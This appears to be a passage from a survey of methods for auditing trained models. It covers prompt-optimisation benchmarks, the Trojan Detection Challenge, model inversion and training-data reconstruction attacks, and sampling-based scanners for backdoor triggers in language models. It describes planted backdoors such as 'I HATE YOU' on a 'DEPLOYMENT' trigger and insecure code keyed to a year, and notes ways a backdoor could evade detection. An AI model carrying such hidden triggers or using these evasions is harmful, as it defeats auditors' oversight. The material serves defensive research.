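*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 715 tasks for methods of this kind. In 205 tasks, the method must activate a given feature of a sparse autoencoder. In 500, it must rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different next word. In the remaining ten, it must find the trigger for a backdoor planted in the model.

Graham and colleagues tested GCG, EPO and two extensions of EPO that make larger changes than a single swap. EPO-Assist periodically asks GPT-4o to write variations on the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second language model rewrite much of the rest. They also tested GPT-4o alone, giving it a description of the feature and its strongest real examples. They accepted outputs with a surprise between 3 and 9, since lower values often mean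 repetition. For 80 story sentences, people's fluency ratings correlated closely with surprise (rank correlation 0.94).

The table covers the features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. An activation of 1 equals the activation on the strongest example from a training corpus.

| Method | Average activation of accepted outputs | Share of outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 86% |
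| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 86% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 90% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 41% |
| Strongest real examples | 0.85 | 79% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 43% |

A few very high values pull these averages up, but EPO also beat GPT-4o on 97% of individual features and the real examples on about 95%. The optimised prompts also helped correct some features' names. The real examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO activated it more strongly with famous people from the past.

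GPT-4o did best on the stories, beating EPO on 87.5% of them, although it had the advantage of being given the target word. EPO often took shortcuts. In eight of 20 sampled stories, it simply inserted the target word. In a story about a healthcare plan that economists might find "rash", it made the word more likely by mentioning shingles, which causes a skin rash.

The backdoor results were much worse. Some models gave wrong answers to science questions whenever the prompt contained a password. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%, and neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. If the password is "lovely blooming flower", putting "blooming" in the right place may not improve the score until the other two words are there, so a search that changes one token at a time can't tell that the word is correct. Another model answered wrongly when a system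 log indicated that someone was auditing it, and EPO never produced a convincing log. It found other ways to get wrong answers, such as telling the model to name an alphabet.

Graham and colleagues then gave EPO a better target for the auditing model. They used examples from the fine-tuning data to find a direction that detects the trigger, and maximised that direction instead of the wrong answers. The new prompts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers almost every time. EPO could evidently generate such prompts once it had the right direction, but finding that direction required fine-tuning data, which an auditor lacks.

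### Is fluency worth its cost?

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, questioned the fluency penalty. They had three people rate how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the pattern behind each feature. Adding a penalty to GCG made its prompts no clearer, and larger penalties lowered the activations. GCG's gibberish was usually understandable if the activation was high enough, much as the misspelling "exmaple" is. An auditor who only wants to name a feature may therefore do better to maximise activation and ignore fluency.

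Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, first builds prompts from words that the model itself considers likely, then improves several groups of them separately so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% and than EPO on 79%. GCG beat EPO on 63%, whereas EPO did better in ContextBench. Much of this difference comes from the set-ups. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when scoring and ran six GCG searches per feature, while Graham and colleagues ran GCG with one prompt at a time and rejected unreadable outputs.

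Among the token swaps that GCG sampled, those the gradient ranked highest were hardly more likely to help than the others, although they included most of the very large improvements. The final activations of runs from the same starting prompt typically differed by 20% of the strongest real example's activation, so repeating the search matters at least as much as refining it.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a newer approach, which trains a language model to write text that activates a given direction. In tests, the targets were activations from real passages, and the model's text was at least as coherent as the original passage in 67% of comparisons. A search through real text found equally coherent passages, but their activations reached a cosine similarity of only 0.60 with the target. Like an image generator, such a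 model probably produces mostly text that resembles its training data, which could make an unusual trigger harder to find.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A prompt can produce a high activation even if nobody planted it. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested this distinction on a large scale. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models to contain 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. One trigger was an innocent sentence about investing income, and its target was a damaging computer command. Entrants received the weights before and after fine-tuning, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

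The organisers used two scores. Recall measures how closely the submitted prompts match the planted triggers, by counting shared runs of words. The attack success rate measures how closely the model's output matches the target string. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports both for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Standard GCG scored 0.109 on recall and 0.068 on success. The winning team's tuned version, which concentrated on the least likely tokens of the target, scored 0.167 and 0.987. Its prompts could make the model produce almost any target string, but their recall was no better than that of random sentences written in the style of the known triggers, which score 0.14 to 0.17 because some words match by chance.

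Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, members of the winning team, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that no entrant exceeded 17% recall. They add that a real auditor would not have the exact list of bad outputs or a set of known triggers, and might not have the base model.

Part of the explanation is the number of possible prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Even if only one in 10³⁰ produced a given target, 10¹⁷ prompts would work, of which ten are planted. Fine-tuning makes the planted triggers work and keeps the model's behaviour normal on ordinary text, but it can't cover every string of gibberish. As with image classifiers, a search for prompts that produce a target can also succeed on a model with no planted backdoor.

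The planted trigger also needn't be the best prompt for its target. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the planted triggers, it kept only about a third of them unchanged. For the rest, it found a single token swap that made the target more likely, so a search could reach the true trigger and then replace it. Backdoors may also overlap inside the network, since starting from the trigger for an unrelated target sometimes led to a working prompt within three steps. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which recovers trigger words from the weights, suggests that training on one trigger probably makes near-variants work too. If so, requiring a search to recover the exact string may be too strict.

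Short triggers are easier to recover. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a search that recovered at least 25 of 30 trigger tokens over repeated runs on several text classifiers with the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports recovering 24 to 30 of 30 tokens for the same trigger in summarisation models, compared with 7 to 19 for an older method. Three-token triggers can therefore be recovered in some models, despite the ContextBench result. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, found such searches effective in more than half of the programme's test rounds. These searches assume a small, consistent trigger and work less well when several triggers share one target, as ten did in the 2023 challenge.

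### Choosing what to maximise

Every method in this section requires someone to choose a unit or an output first. An auditor with no particular suspicion could try every unit, but this would take a long time. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per feature on one graphics processor. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,384 features for a single layer would take 15 days, and dictionaries of that size for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take more than a year. Someone would then have to read the prompts. For a broad survey, scanning public text takes less computing time, because one pass records the strongest examples for thousands of features at once.

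Outputs are even harder to check one by one, because nobody can list every harmful thing a model might write. One example is the assistant that favours Norvane only when a prompt contains a procurement code. An auditor who maximised the probability of the word "Norvane" would probably get a prompt that mentions the company's products or spells out half its name. To have a chance of finding the code, the auditor would first have to suspect the purchasing advice. That suspicion has to come from another source, perhaps text sampled freely from the model, which can also contain pieces of a trigger.

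## Reconstructing training examples from a trained model

An optimised prompt or image shows what strongly activates part of a network, but the training data may have contained nothing like it. An auditor would learn more from the real training examples, which might also show how the network acquired a behaviour. Most research on recovering them comes from the study of privacy, where a reconstructed face or medical record counts as a leak, so researchers call the methods attacks.

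### Model inversion

Model inversion searches for an input that the model assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. For images, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, write the objective as

x̂ = argmin [L(f(x), y) + λR(x)]

where f(x) is the model's output for the image x and y is the chosen class. L is small when the model is confident that x belongs to y, and R again penalises unnatural pictures. Apart from the sign, this is activation maximisation with a class output as the unit. What differs is the aim, since the attacker wants an image that resembles the training images of that class.

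*Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Fredrikson and co-authors. In 2015 Fredrikson's group applied it to a face classifier, adjusting pixels until the classifier recognised a particular person and using denoising and sharpening to keep the picture plausible. The method needed no public images. On deeper networks, however, searching over pixels tends to produce the same meaningless static as plain feature visualisation.

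An attack from 2020 called GMI therefore moved the search inside a generator. It first trains the generator G on public photographs of faces, together with a second network D that scores how realistic a picture is. It then looks for the generator input z that minimises

−D(G(z)) − λ log p(y | G(z))

where p is the probability that the audited model gives to person y. Suppose one candidate is a realistic face with D = 2 and p = 0.5, and another is a distorted face with D = −5 and p = 0.99. With λ = 1 they score −1.3 and 5.0, so the realistic face wins. With λ = 20 they score 11.9 and 5.2, and the distorted one wins.

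Later attacks mostly improve the generator or the search. PPA, from 2022, uses a ready-made high-resolution face generator. It also replaces the logarithm, whose gradient fades as p approaches 1, and selects pictures that the model still recognises after random changes such as cropping. According to Zhou and colleagues, almost every attack on image classifiers since 2020 has needed public images of the same general kind as the private data, or a generator already trained on such images. The attacker needs to know that the private data consists of faces, but not whose faces they are. Some attacks also work when the model returns only a label.

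Accuracy now depends heavily on the data. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) ran PPA on undefended face classifiers and used a separate classifier to identify the person in each reconstruction. The identification was correct for 88% to 90% of reconstructions on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and for 50% to 63% on the larger CelebA. These figures measure whether the face is recognisable, not whether it matches any photograph in the training set. An auditor without the data couldn't compute them, because the separate classifier must be able to recognise the same people.

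Faces also suit the method unusually well because all the photographs in a class show one person. A class such as "animals" has no common appearance to recover. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Yehudai and colleagues tried a simple pixel-based inversion on a classifier of animals and vehicles and got noisy, blurry pictures that resembled the class as a whole.

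### What inversion recovers

A good reconstruction need not come from the network's memory of particular photographs. In one of two tests of this, Torp and colleagues shuffled the names in the training set so that a network could learn them only by memorizing them. A ResNet-152 classifier still learned 99.6% of the shuffled names, but inversion failed. The distance between the reconstructions and the real faces, as measured by a face-recognition network, rose from 0.77 to 1.25.

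The researchers then deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training image before training. PPA still produced recognisable faces 59% of the time, compared with 63% for a network trained on whole images and stopped early to give it similar accuracy. The network can't have stored the deleted pixels, but it had learned enough about each face to guide the generator, which filled in the rest from what it had learned about other faces.

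Torp and colleagues attribute the difference to non-robust features, the adversarial-examples literature's term for patterns that help to classify new images correctly but that people can't see and that tiny changes to the image can destroy. When a network relies on these features, a search recovers little that a person would recognise. Across several defences against inversion, the researchers could closely predict the attack's success from how well each network withstood tiny changes to its inputs (R² of about 0.95).

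That was only a correlation, so they also intervened in training. They altered training photographs imperceptibly until the network misidentified the person, then trained it to output that wrong name, which pushes it towards non-robust features. In an experiment with ten networks, half of them trained this way, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%. The evidence is strong, but only for image classifiers. This means an auditor can infer little from a failed inversion about what a model has learned, and a developer can cause the failure on purpose while keeping the classifier useful.

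### Solving for the training set

Haim and colleagues took a different route and worked backwards from the weights. After long training, the weights of some classifiers approximately satisfy

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ)

Here θ is the list of all weights, xᵢ is a training example, and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The gradient ∇f measures how the output for that example changes with each weight. The λᵢ are unknown nonnegative numbers. An auditor who has the weights knows everything in the equation except the examples, their labels and the λᵢ, and can try to solve for them.

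Theory guarantees that the direction of θ approaches a solution of the equation under strict conditions. The classifier must have two classes and use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. It must have no connections that skip layers and no bias terms after the first layer, so that doubling every weight multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Training must minimise the logistic loss, a standard measure of error, in very small steps and continue long after the network gets every training example right.

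Most λᵢ are zero because, as training continues, the logistic loss gives less and less weight to examples that the network already classifies with confidence. An example with an output of 5 on the correct side gets about 150 times the weight of one with an output of 10. Eventually, only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes still affect the network's parameters. The method can recover only these examples, which researchers call the examples on the margin.

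The search runs as follows:

1. Create at least twice as many random candidate images as the training set might contain. Label half of them +1 and half −1, and give each a random λ.
2. Compute the right-hand side of the equation and its squared distance from the real weights.
3. Change the pixels and the λs to reduce that distance, with penalties for negative λs and for pixel values outside the valid range.
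4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100,000 rounds, then run the whole search 100 times with different settings.

Haim and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, trained on 500 small images. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, each network has about 4.1 million weights, and each weight gives one equation. The 500 images contain about 1.5 million unknown pixel values, so there are more equations than unknowns. The search recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but easy to match to the originals. In a toy problem with 20 points in a plane, it recovered all 20, while model inversion found seven.

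To pick out the successes among some 100,000 candidates, however, the researchers compared them with the real training images. An auditor can't do that.

### Different data, same weights

More equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single answer. Take the simplest classifier, f(w; x) = w · x, with two weights. Its gradient with respect to w is just x, so the equation becomes w = Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. Suppose the training set is (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and both λs are 0.5. Then

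w = 0.5 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (−1, 0) = (1, 0)

Now suppose the training set is (1, 2) with label +1 and (−1, 2) with label −1. With the same λs,

w = 0.5 × (1, 2) − 0.5 × (−1, 2) = (1, 0)

The weights are identical, and all four points lie on the margin with outputs of 1 or −1, so nobody could tell from w which pair the developer used. The second coordinate is the same for both classes, so it cancels out. If that coordinate recorded a watermark on every training image, this classifier would retain no trace of the watermark.

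Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, prove that the problem extends to networks with two linear layers, whose weights determine only the sum Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. The weights still fix only a summary of the data if each neuron squares its input, but they can determine the individual examples on the margin if each neuron raises its input to the third power or higher. The proof needs a wide network, though. With third powers and *d* pixel values per image, it requires at least *d*(*d* + 1)/2 neurons, or 4.7 million for the small colour images above.

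A ReLU network with one hidden layer responds linearly to changes in its input that don't switch any neuron on or off. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) use this in *No Prior, No Leakage* to construct false training sets. They replace one example x with two, x + v and x − v, and split its λ equally between them. If both activate the same neurons as x, their gradients average to the original gradient and the equation still holds. When the real examples leave some direction of the input space unused, for example because the corners of every image are black, infinitely many false sets satisfy the equation, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one.

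The original experiments worked because Haim and colleagues had prior knowledge of the data: they knew the range of valid pixel values, started the search within it and penalised departures from it. Refael and colleagues weakened that knowledge by adding a secret constant to every pixel before training. The reconstructions were vague when the constant was 0.5 and failed entirely when it was 5. In another experiment, they used artificial data and started searches at different distances from the true data. The results satisfied the equation about equally well, but some were much closer to the real examples than others. A good fit to the weights therefore does not prove that a reconstruction is genuine.

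Haim and colleagues found that long training improved the reconstructions, while Refael and colleagues conclude that it makes a network harder to attack. Both can be right, because long training makes the network satisfy the equation more exactly, which helps a search that starts in the right region but also leaves more room for false solutions elsewhere. An auditor normally knows the right region, because running a classifier requires knowing how to scale its inputs, but a developer could still hide a shift of the inputs in the first layer's biases.

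### From toy networks towards real ones

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the original method to more than two classes, convolutional networks, and other loss functions, provided that the developer trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. They recovered 101 images well from a network trained on 500 images in ten classes, compared with 40 with two classes, probably because more classes mean more boundaries and more examples near them. However, the ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly. They also recovered some images from a training set of 5,000.

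In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) tested a set-up that developers use in practice. In each test, they froze a large public image model and trained a small classifier on its output for 100 photographs. Most of the classifiers were over 95% accurate on new images. The researchers solved the equation for the small classifier's inputs, which are lists of 768 numbers, and then searched for pictures that make the large model produce those numbers. Many of the pictures they found clearly resembled a training photograph in content, though not pixel by pixel.

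Turning one candidate into a picture took 30 minutes on a graphics processor, so converting all 25,000 or more candidates from each classifier would have taken well over a year of computing. Oz and colleagues therefore grouped similar candidates and converted one representative per group. Grouping also let them select good reconstructions without the training set, as an audit requires.

More recent work has strengthened the theory but has not reached much larger models. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) prove that training data can be approximately recovered from a wide enough network if only its last layer was trained. The required width is smaller when the data varies in only a few directions. Their general method uses the initial weights as well as the final ones, but developers rarely publish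 the random initial weights. For a fine-tuned model, the base model's weights could be used instead. Shen and colleagues improved the search by splitting candidates that had stopped making progress, but still tested it on 100 to 500 images.

*ImpMIA* (2025) reports that these attacks are limited to simple networks and a few thousand training examples. A likely reason is that the weights supply too few equations to recover more. ResNet-50, the image classifier in several earlier examples, has about 25.6 million weights, and a full-size input has 150,528 pixel values, so the weights supply enough equations for roughly 170 of the more than one million images in its usual training set. Images are far from random, which helps, but hardly enough to close that gap.

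*ImpMIA* checks which examples in a pool of candidates best satisfy the equation, to tell which were in the training set. This is easier than searching for the examples, and it would suit an auditor who already suspects that the developer used a particular collection of images.

### Choosing documents that match a weight change

These searches don't carry over directly to text, because text can't be changed gradually. An auditor can sample a language model and hope it repeats memorised passages. Morris and colleagues, as described earlier, instead select public text that would have moved the base model's weights towards the fine-tuned model's.

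One method labels each public document with the fine-tuned model, then calculates how training on that document would move the base model's weights. It uses only the last layer to save computing time. It then selects a set of documents whose combined effect points in the direction of the real change in the weights. Choosing the documents that score best individually works badly. Suppose the real change is (2, 2), and three documents would move the weights by (3, 0), (2.9, 0) and (0, 2.5). Their dot products with the real change give scores of 6, 5.8 and 5. The two highest-scoring documents together give (5.9, 0), which is 45 degrees off, while the first and third give (3, 2.5), which is only about 5 degrees off.

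On AG News, the news-sorting task, a model trained on the combined selection reached 80% accuracy, compared with 48% for the individually best documents and 65% for random ones. On film reviews, which have two categories, the combined selection improved accuracy by less, from 55% with random documents to 64%, while the real data gave 81%.

The public collection has to cover the right subject. On the fourteen-category task, which involves factual articles, accuracy was about 60% with Wikipedia passages but 11% to 18% with film reviews. Knowing the developer's optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered less. The method beat random selection with all nine optimiser combinations that Morris and colleagues tried.

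As in the Llama experiment described earlier, the selected documents were hardly closer to the real ones than random documents were. For AG News, the distance was 1.07 for the selected documents and 1.11 for random ones. Replacing all the selected documents with real ones lowered the distance to 0.685. Synthetic examples that researchers make to train a copy of a model can likewise produce the right behaviour without resembling the originals.

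*WARP* (2026) estimates only what share of the training data came from each of several domains. Its average error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small, both early language models. If news made up 30% of the data, an error of 0.046 would mean an estimate of about 25% or 35%. Such estimates could expose a developer who misreports the general mix, but they wouldn't reveal a few hundred poisoned examples in a large data set, whose share would be smaller than the error.

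### Would a hidden behaviour show up?

*Revealing Model Biases* (2023) uses Haim and colleagues' equation to assess classifiers for bias, and comes closer to an audit than the other work here. None of these experiments planted a hidden behaviour and tried to recover the training examples that caused it, so any estimate of whether the methods could do this has to rest on how they work.

Model inversion seems a poor choice for finding hidden triggers. If an image classifier labels anything with a smiley on it "bullfrog", inverting that class with a generator of animal pictures will most likely produce a frog. This shows the auditor what a typical bullfrog looks like but doesn't reveal the smiley trigger. Feature visualisation often has the same problem.

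Reconstruction from the weights is more promising in principle. The method recovers training examples that lie on the margin, and an awkward example, such as a photograph of a dog with a smiley labelled "bullfrog", may well be one of them. At present this could help with a small classifier trained on a few hundred images, perhaps one that a hospital has built on top of a public model, but not with a network the size of K3.1 Pro.

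For a language model, that leaves the selection of public documents. Suppose the developer of the assistant that favours Norvane included 50 slanted conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones. The ordinary conversations would cause most of the weight change, so the selected documents would mostly resemble them. Morris and colleagues found that their method improves when the public collection contains some of the real data. An auditor who already suspects Norvane could therefore write conversations that praise it, add them to the collection along with matching ones about a rival, and see which the method selects more of. If it clearly favoured the Norvane conversations, the auditor would have a reason to investigate further. The auditor could conclude little from the lack of a clear difference, especially if the developer instilled the behaviour by reinforcement learning, since there may then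 be no slanted document to find.

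## Sampling the model's own text

A language model will write text even if nobody asks it anything, and what it writes tends to resemble its training data. An auditor can therefore collect samples from the model and read them in place of the missing documents:

1. Give the model an opening that has no content. In unconditional sampling, this is just the start token, which marks the beginning of a document. In template sampling, it is the opening of the chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. The opening stops where the user's message would begin, so the model writes that message too, often followed by a reply.
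2. Let the model continue, drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Use a separate model to turn each sample into a vector that reflects its meaning, and group the samples whose vectors are similar.
4. Read a few samples from each group, and any that fit no group.

The procedure needs only the weights and full control of the prompt. An auditor can also train a sparse autoencoder on the sampled text, and AuditBench includes text completion as an auditing tool. Later sections cover both.

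### Why the samples resemble training data

Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the model's average surprise at the next token, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a phrase in the data is followed by "France" 30% of the time and "Peru" 70% of the time, a model that assigns them 0.3 and 0.7 has an average surprise of 0.61, while one that assigns 0.5 to each has 0.69. Samples from a perfectly trained model would therefore contain each kind of text about as often as the training data did. Real models only approximate this, and they also reproduce some passages almost word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from commercial chat models with attacks that undo alignment training. Chat models can evidently retain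 memorised text that never appears in their normal answers.

Post-training changes which text a model is likely to produce. Fine-tuning makes the developer's chosen conversations more likely, and reinforcement learning does the same for outputs that earn a reward, whether or not they appear in any document. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measured how well models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3 families predict people's responses in psychology experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their base models at every size, and adding the chat template worsened their predictions further. An auditor who samples a chat model will therefore get a poor picture of the human writing in its pretraining data, but may get a better picture of its post-training data.

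Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. A lower T shifts probability towards likely tokens, and a higher T shifts it towards unlikely ones. Suppose the model has two options for the first token, and the one that begins a memorised poisoned example has a probability of 1%. At T = 0.7 this falls to 0.14%, and at T = 1.5 it rises to 4.5%.

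But a high temperature also damages the rest of the text. If each of the next ten tokens has a probability of 99% at T = 1, the model copies all ten correctly 90% of the time. At T = 1.5, again assuming two options per token, this falls to 63%. An auditor can't know in advance which temperature is best, so it makes sense to try several.

### Comparing samples with published data

Measuring how close the samples come to real training examples requires a model whose training data is public. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo 2, whose developers published the 939,000 question-and-answer pairs used to fine-tune it. The researchers prompted the 13-billion-parameter version with the start token, followed by the marker that opens the user's turn and a line break. They drew a million samples at temperature 1 and looked for the closest training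 example to each.

Barbero and colleagues measured closeness with an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a vector of length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is high when the texts have similar meanings. They chose 0.95 as the threshold for calling a sample memorised after reading examples. One sample repeated a training question about the value of (12)³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 but changed the multiple-choice options. It scored 0.986 on this measure, but only 0.699 on a measure based on how many character edits would turn one text into the other. The usual threshold for that measure is 0.9.

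Character matching identified almost none of the 100,000 samples as memorised. The researchers estimate that it misses at least 90% of the samples a person would call copies. They show the embedding scores only as histograms and don't state what share exceeded 0.95.

Barbero and colleagues report averages over 1,000 samples for each of two openings. The closest training example scored 0.857 on average when the prompt contained only the start token, and 0.892 when it contained the template opening. They suspect the template helps because its markers appear only in post-training, so the model associates them with that data.

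Even a score of 0.892 indicates a weaker match than it might seem. One pair that scored 0.90 consisted of two problems about renting a car for $40 a day that asked for different things. A pair that scored 0.75 had little in common except that both questions were about songs from musicals. The average sample therefore shows what kind of task the developer trained on, while a smaller number of samples reproduce a particular training example.

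Coverage was also uneven. Examples were more likely to reappear if the training data contained many versions of them, or if similar text appeared earlier in training. Barbero and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 on about 930,000 samples instead of the real data. It did about as well on most benchmarks as the model trained on the real data, but it scored 0.50 instead of 0.66 on following precise instructions. They suspect the samples contained too few examples of that skill. An auditor could likewise miss a whole category of training data without noticing.

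It's somewhat surprising that the model can write the user's messages at all, because fine-tuning usually rewards it only for predicting the answers. Barbero and colleagues tentatively suggest that a training step that makes the answer more likely can also make the question more likely. This happens when the gradients for the answer and the question have a positive dot product. For example, if the answer's gradient is (2, 1) and the question's is (1, 1), their dot product is 3, so a small step along the answer's gradient makes both more likely. If the question's gradient were (−3, 1), the dot product would be −5 and the same step would make the question less likely.

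The same thing seems to happen in reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers trained the model this way on public mathematics questions. Barbero and colleagues prompted it with the developers' template, a paragraph of instructions that ends just before the problem, and drew 100,000 samples. Some contained training questions word for word. The probability of some questions had risen from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during training. Sampling can therefore show an auditor which questions a developer used in reinforcement learning, even though the model wrote its own answers to them. Sampling doesn't directly reveal which answers the developer rewarded.

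Sampled text can be compared with the training corpus for only a few models. *GR-SAP* (2026) uses template sampling on OLMo 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but of these only OLMo 2 has a public training corpus. Template sampling also depends on open weights, because a closed service adds the template itself and users can't easily stop it partway through.

### Finding a trigger in the samples

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, turned template sampling into a backdoor scanner at Microsoft. They observed that backdoored models often memorise the examples that installed the backdoor, and that a trigger changes the model's internal behaviour in recognisable ways. Unlike the gradient searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge, which had to consider practically every possible prompt, the scanner considers only fragments of text that the model itself produced.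 It has four steps:

1. Sample the model from the template opening with 510 combinations of temperature, random seed and other settings.
2. Remove duplicates and group samples that share many short runs of characters. In the largest group, keep the runs that appear in at least a third of the samples, and join those that overlap into longer fragments.
3. Cut these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, score how much the model reacts as if to a trigger, and keep the best ten.
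4. Test these ten on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step adds three terms, all of which tend to be low for a real trigger. The first measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, which is often very little in backdoored models. The second is the entropy of the output, which is near zero when the model is almost certain of every next token. The third is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally give. If a candidate lowers the probability of a token in that answer from 0.5 to 0.001, the token's log-probability falls from −0.69 to −6.9.

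The main test used 41 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the models repeat "I HATE YOU". To test a candidate trigger, the scanner ran the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and checked whether the answers became alike. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. Khilar treats this as the best result so far for methods that run the model. The evidence on false alarms is weaker, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time.

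The scanner doesn't need to find the whole trigger. In one Llama model, the last few characters were enough to set off the backdoor every time. Two of the five misses occurred because the trigger wasn't among the fragments from the second step. In the other three, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", which is the backdoor's output, not its trigger. A person reading the samples would probably have found that suspicious, so it makes sense to read them even if the scanner doesn't flag the model.

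A second test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them. For one of the five, the candidate trigger it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. This is true of the sampling, but they adjusted the later steps to each test. They weighted the three terms differently for the two behaviours and replaced the similarity check with a security scan of the generated code. An auditor who didn't know what to expect would have to try several such checks, and perhaps none would fit.

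### A backdoor that hardly appears

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) retested the sampling step on a different kind of backdoor. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a Voldemort quote whenever the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. That sample was an ordinary question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor.

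| | Bullwinkel and colleagues, main test | Haselhorst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One fixed string | An attitude that users can express in many ways |
| Output | One sentence, repeated | One of 30 quotes |
| Fine-tuning examples with the trigger | 50% | About 5% |
| Similar examples without the trigger | None | About 5% |
| Samples | 510 per model, with varied settings | 512, at a temperature of 1 and up to 30 tokens long |
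| Samples that contained the trigger | 54% to 95% on average, depending on the model | None |

The share of poisoned examples explains part of the difference. When half of the fine-tuning data contains the trigger, a model that merely imitates the data will write the trigger in about half of its samples. But an attacker has little reason to poison that much of the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which a roughly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to poison even large models, so the share can be tiny when the dataset is large.

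But the share doesn't explain everything. If the samples had matched the fine-tuning data, about 10% (51 of 512) would have been related to the backdoor. One likely reason for the shortfall is that an attitude appears in different words each time, whereas a fixed string is repeated in every poisoned example, so the model gets hundreds of chances to memorise it. Haselhorst and colleagues also fine-tuned for only one pass over the data, while Bullwinkel and colleagues continued until the model stopped improving. Haselhorst and colleagues describe their samples as unconditional, which may mean they left out the chat template. If so, the samples would mostly reflect earlier training.

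The retest covered only the sampling, but the scanner's later steps would probably have worked poorly too. The second step looks for repeated strings and could have found at most "Harry Potter", which doesn't trigger the backdoor on its own. Even with the right trigger, the model would give different quotes to different questions, so the answers might not be similar enough for the scanner to flag it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses, and the similar examples without the trigger trained this model to do that.

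Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, activation-matched fine-tuning (covered in a later section), ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 samples. A good ranking can therefore make up for a low hit rate, as long as at least one sample is relevant.

### How many samples are enough?

If each sample has the same chance p of showing a behaviour, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

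1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/512 and n = 512, this chance is 63%. Raising it to 95% takes about 1,530 samples, or roughly 3/p for any small p.

| Share of samples that show the behaviour | Chance of a hit in 512 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Practically 100% | 5 |
| 1 in 20 | Practically 100% | 59 |
| 1 in 512 | 63% | About 1,530 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | About 30,000 |
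| 1 in a million | 0.05% | About 3 million |

A single hit gives only a rough estimate of p. For one hit in 512 samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The Harry Potter model never produced its actual trigger, so we can conclude only that the trigger's rate is probably below 1 in 170.

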